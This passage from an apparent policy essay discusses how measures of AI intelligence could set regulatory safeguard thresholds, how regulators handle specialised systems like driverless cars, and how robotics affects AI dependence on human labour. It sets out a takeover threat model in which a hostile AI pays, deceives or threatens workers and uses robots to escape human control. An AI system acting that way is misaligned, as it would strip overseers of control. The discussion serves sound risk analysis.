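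The definition could affect when safeguards apply to AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits need a measure of intelligence. Suppose the laboratories used Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part score, added movement as an equally weighted eleventh part, and required a new safeguard at 95%. A model with full marks on the first ten parts and zero for movement would score 91%, so the safeguard would not apply to it, however dangerous it was online. A rule tied to a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, would avoid this problem.

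### Harm without general intelligence

A self-driving car can injure people even if it can only drive. A regulator who waited for it to become generally intelligent might never act. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, officials relied on what the cars had done in construction zones. They let the cars keep running on city streets, where the record was better. Regulators can judge a specialised system this way because it has an operating domain, which they can shrink or extend as incidents show where the system fails.

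GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that steered a Toyota around a car park, also proves theorems and writes software. A regulator could confine the Toyota to the car park, but that would not restrict Astra's other uses. If general-purpose models start driving on public roads, regulators will need separate rules for the vehicle and the model.

### Independence from human labour

Physical ability matters for some risks. An AI system in a data centre depends on people to generate its electricity, replace broken parts and make new chips, and those people could refuse. If robots could do all this work, people would lose that means of control. Christiano lists drones and robots among the advantages AI systems might have over humanity, alongside hacking, persuasion and new weapons.

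A system's dependence on people offers limited protection, since the system could pay, deceive or threaten them. But it would have to keep many workers cooperating for years, which would be much harder than breaking into a computer network once. Robots may therefore matter more to whether a hostile system could keep power than to whether it could do damage.

Household tests measure this risk poorly, because a robot that can fold towels in an unfamiliar house may still be unable to repair a power line or run a chip factory. The number of robots matters too, because a model that could control any machine on the first attempt would still be limited to the machines that exist. Governments could monitor this risk better by tracking how many capable robots there are and which essential industrial jobs they can do without human help.
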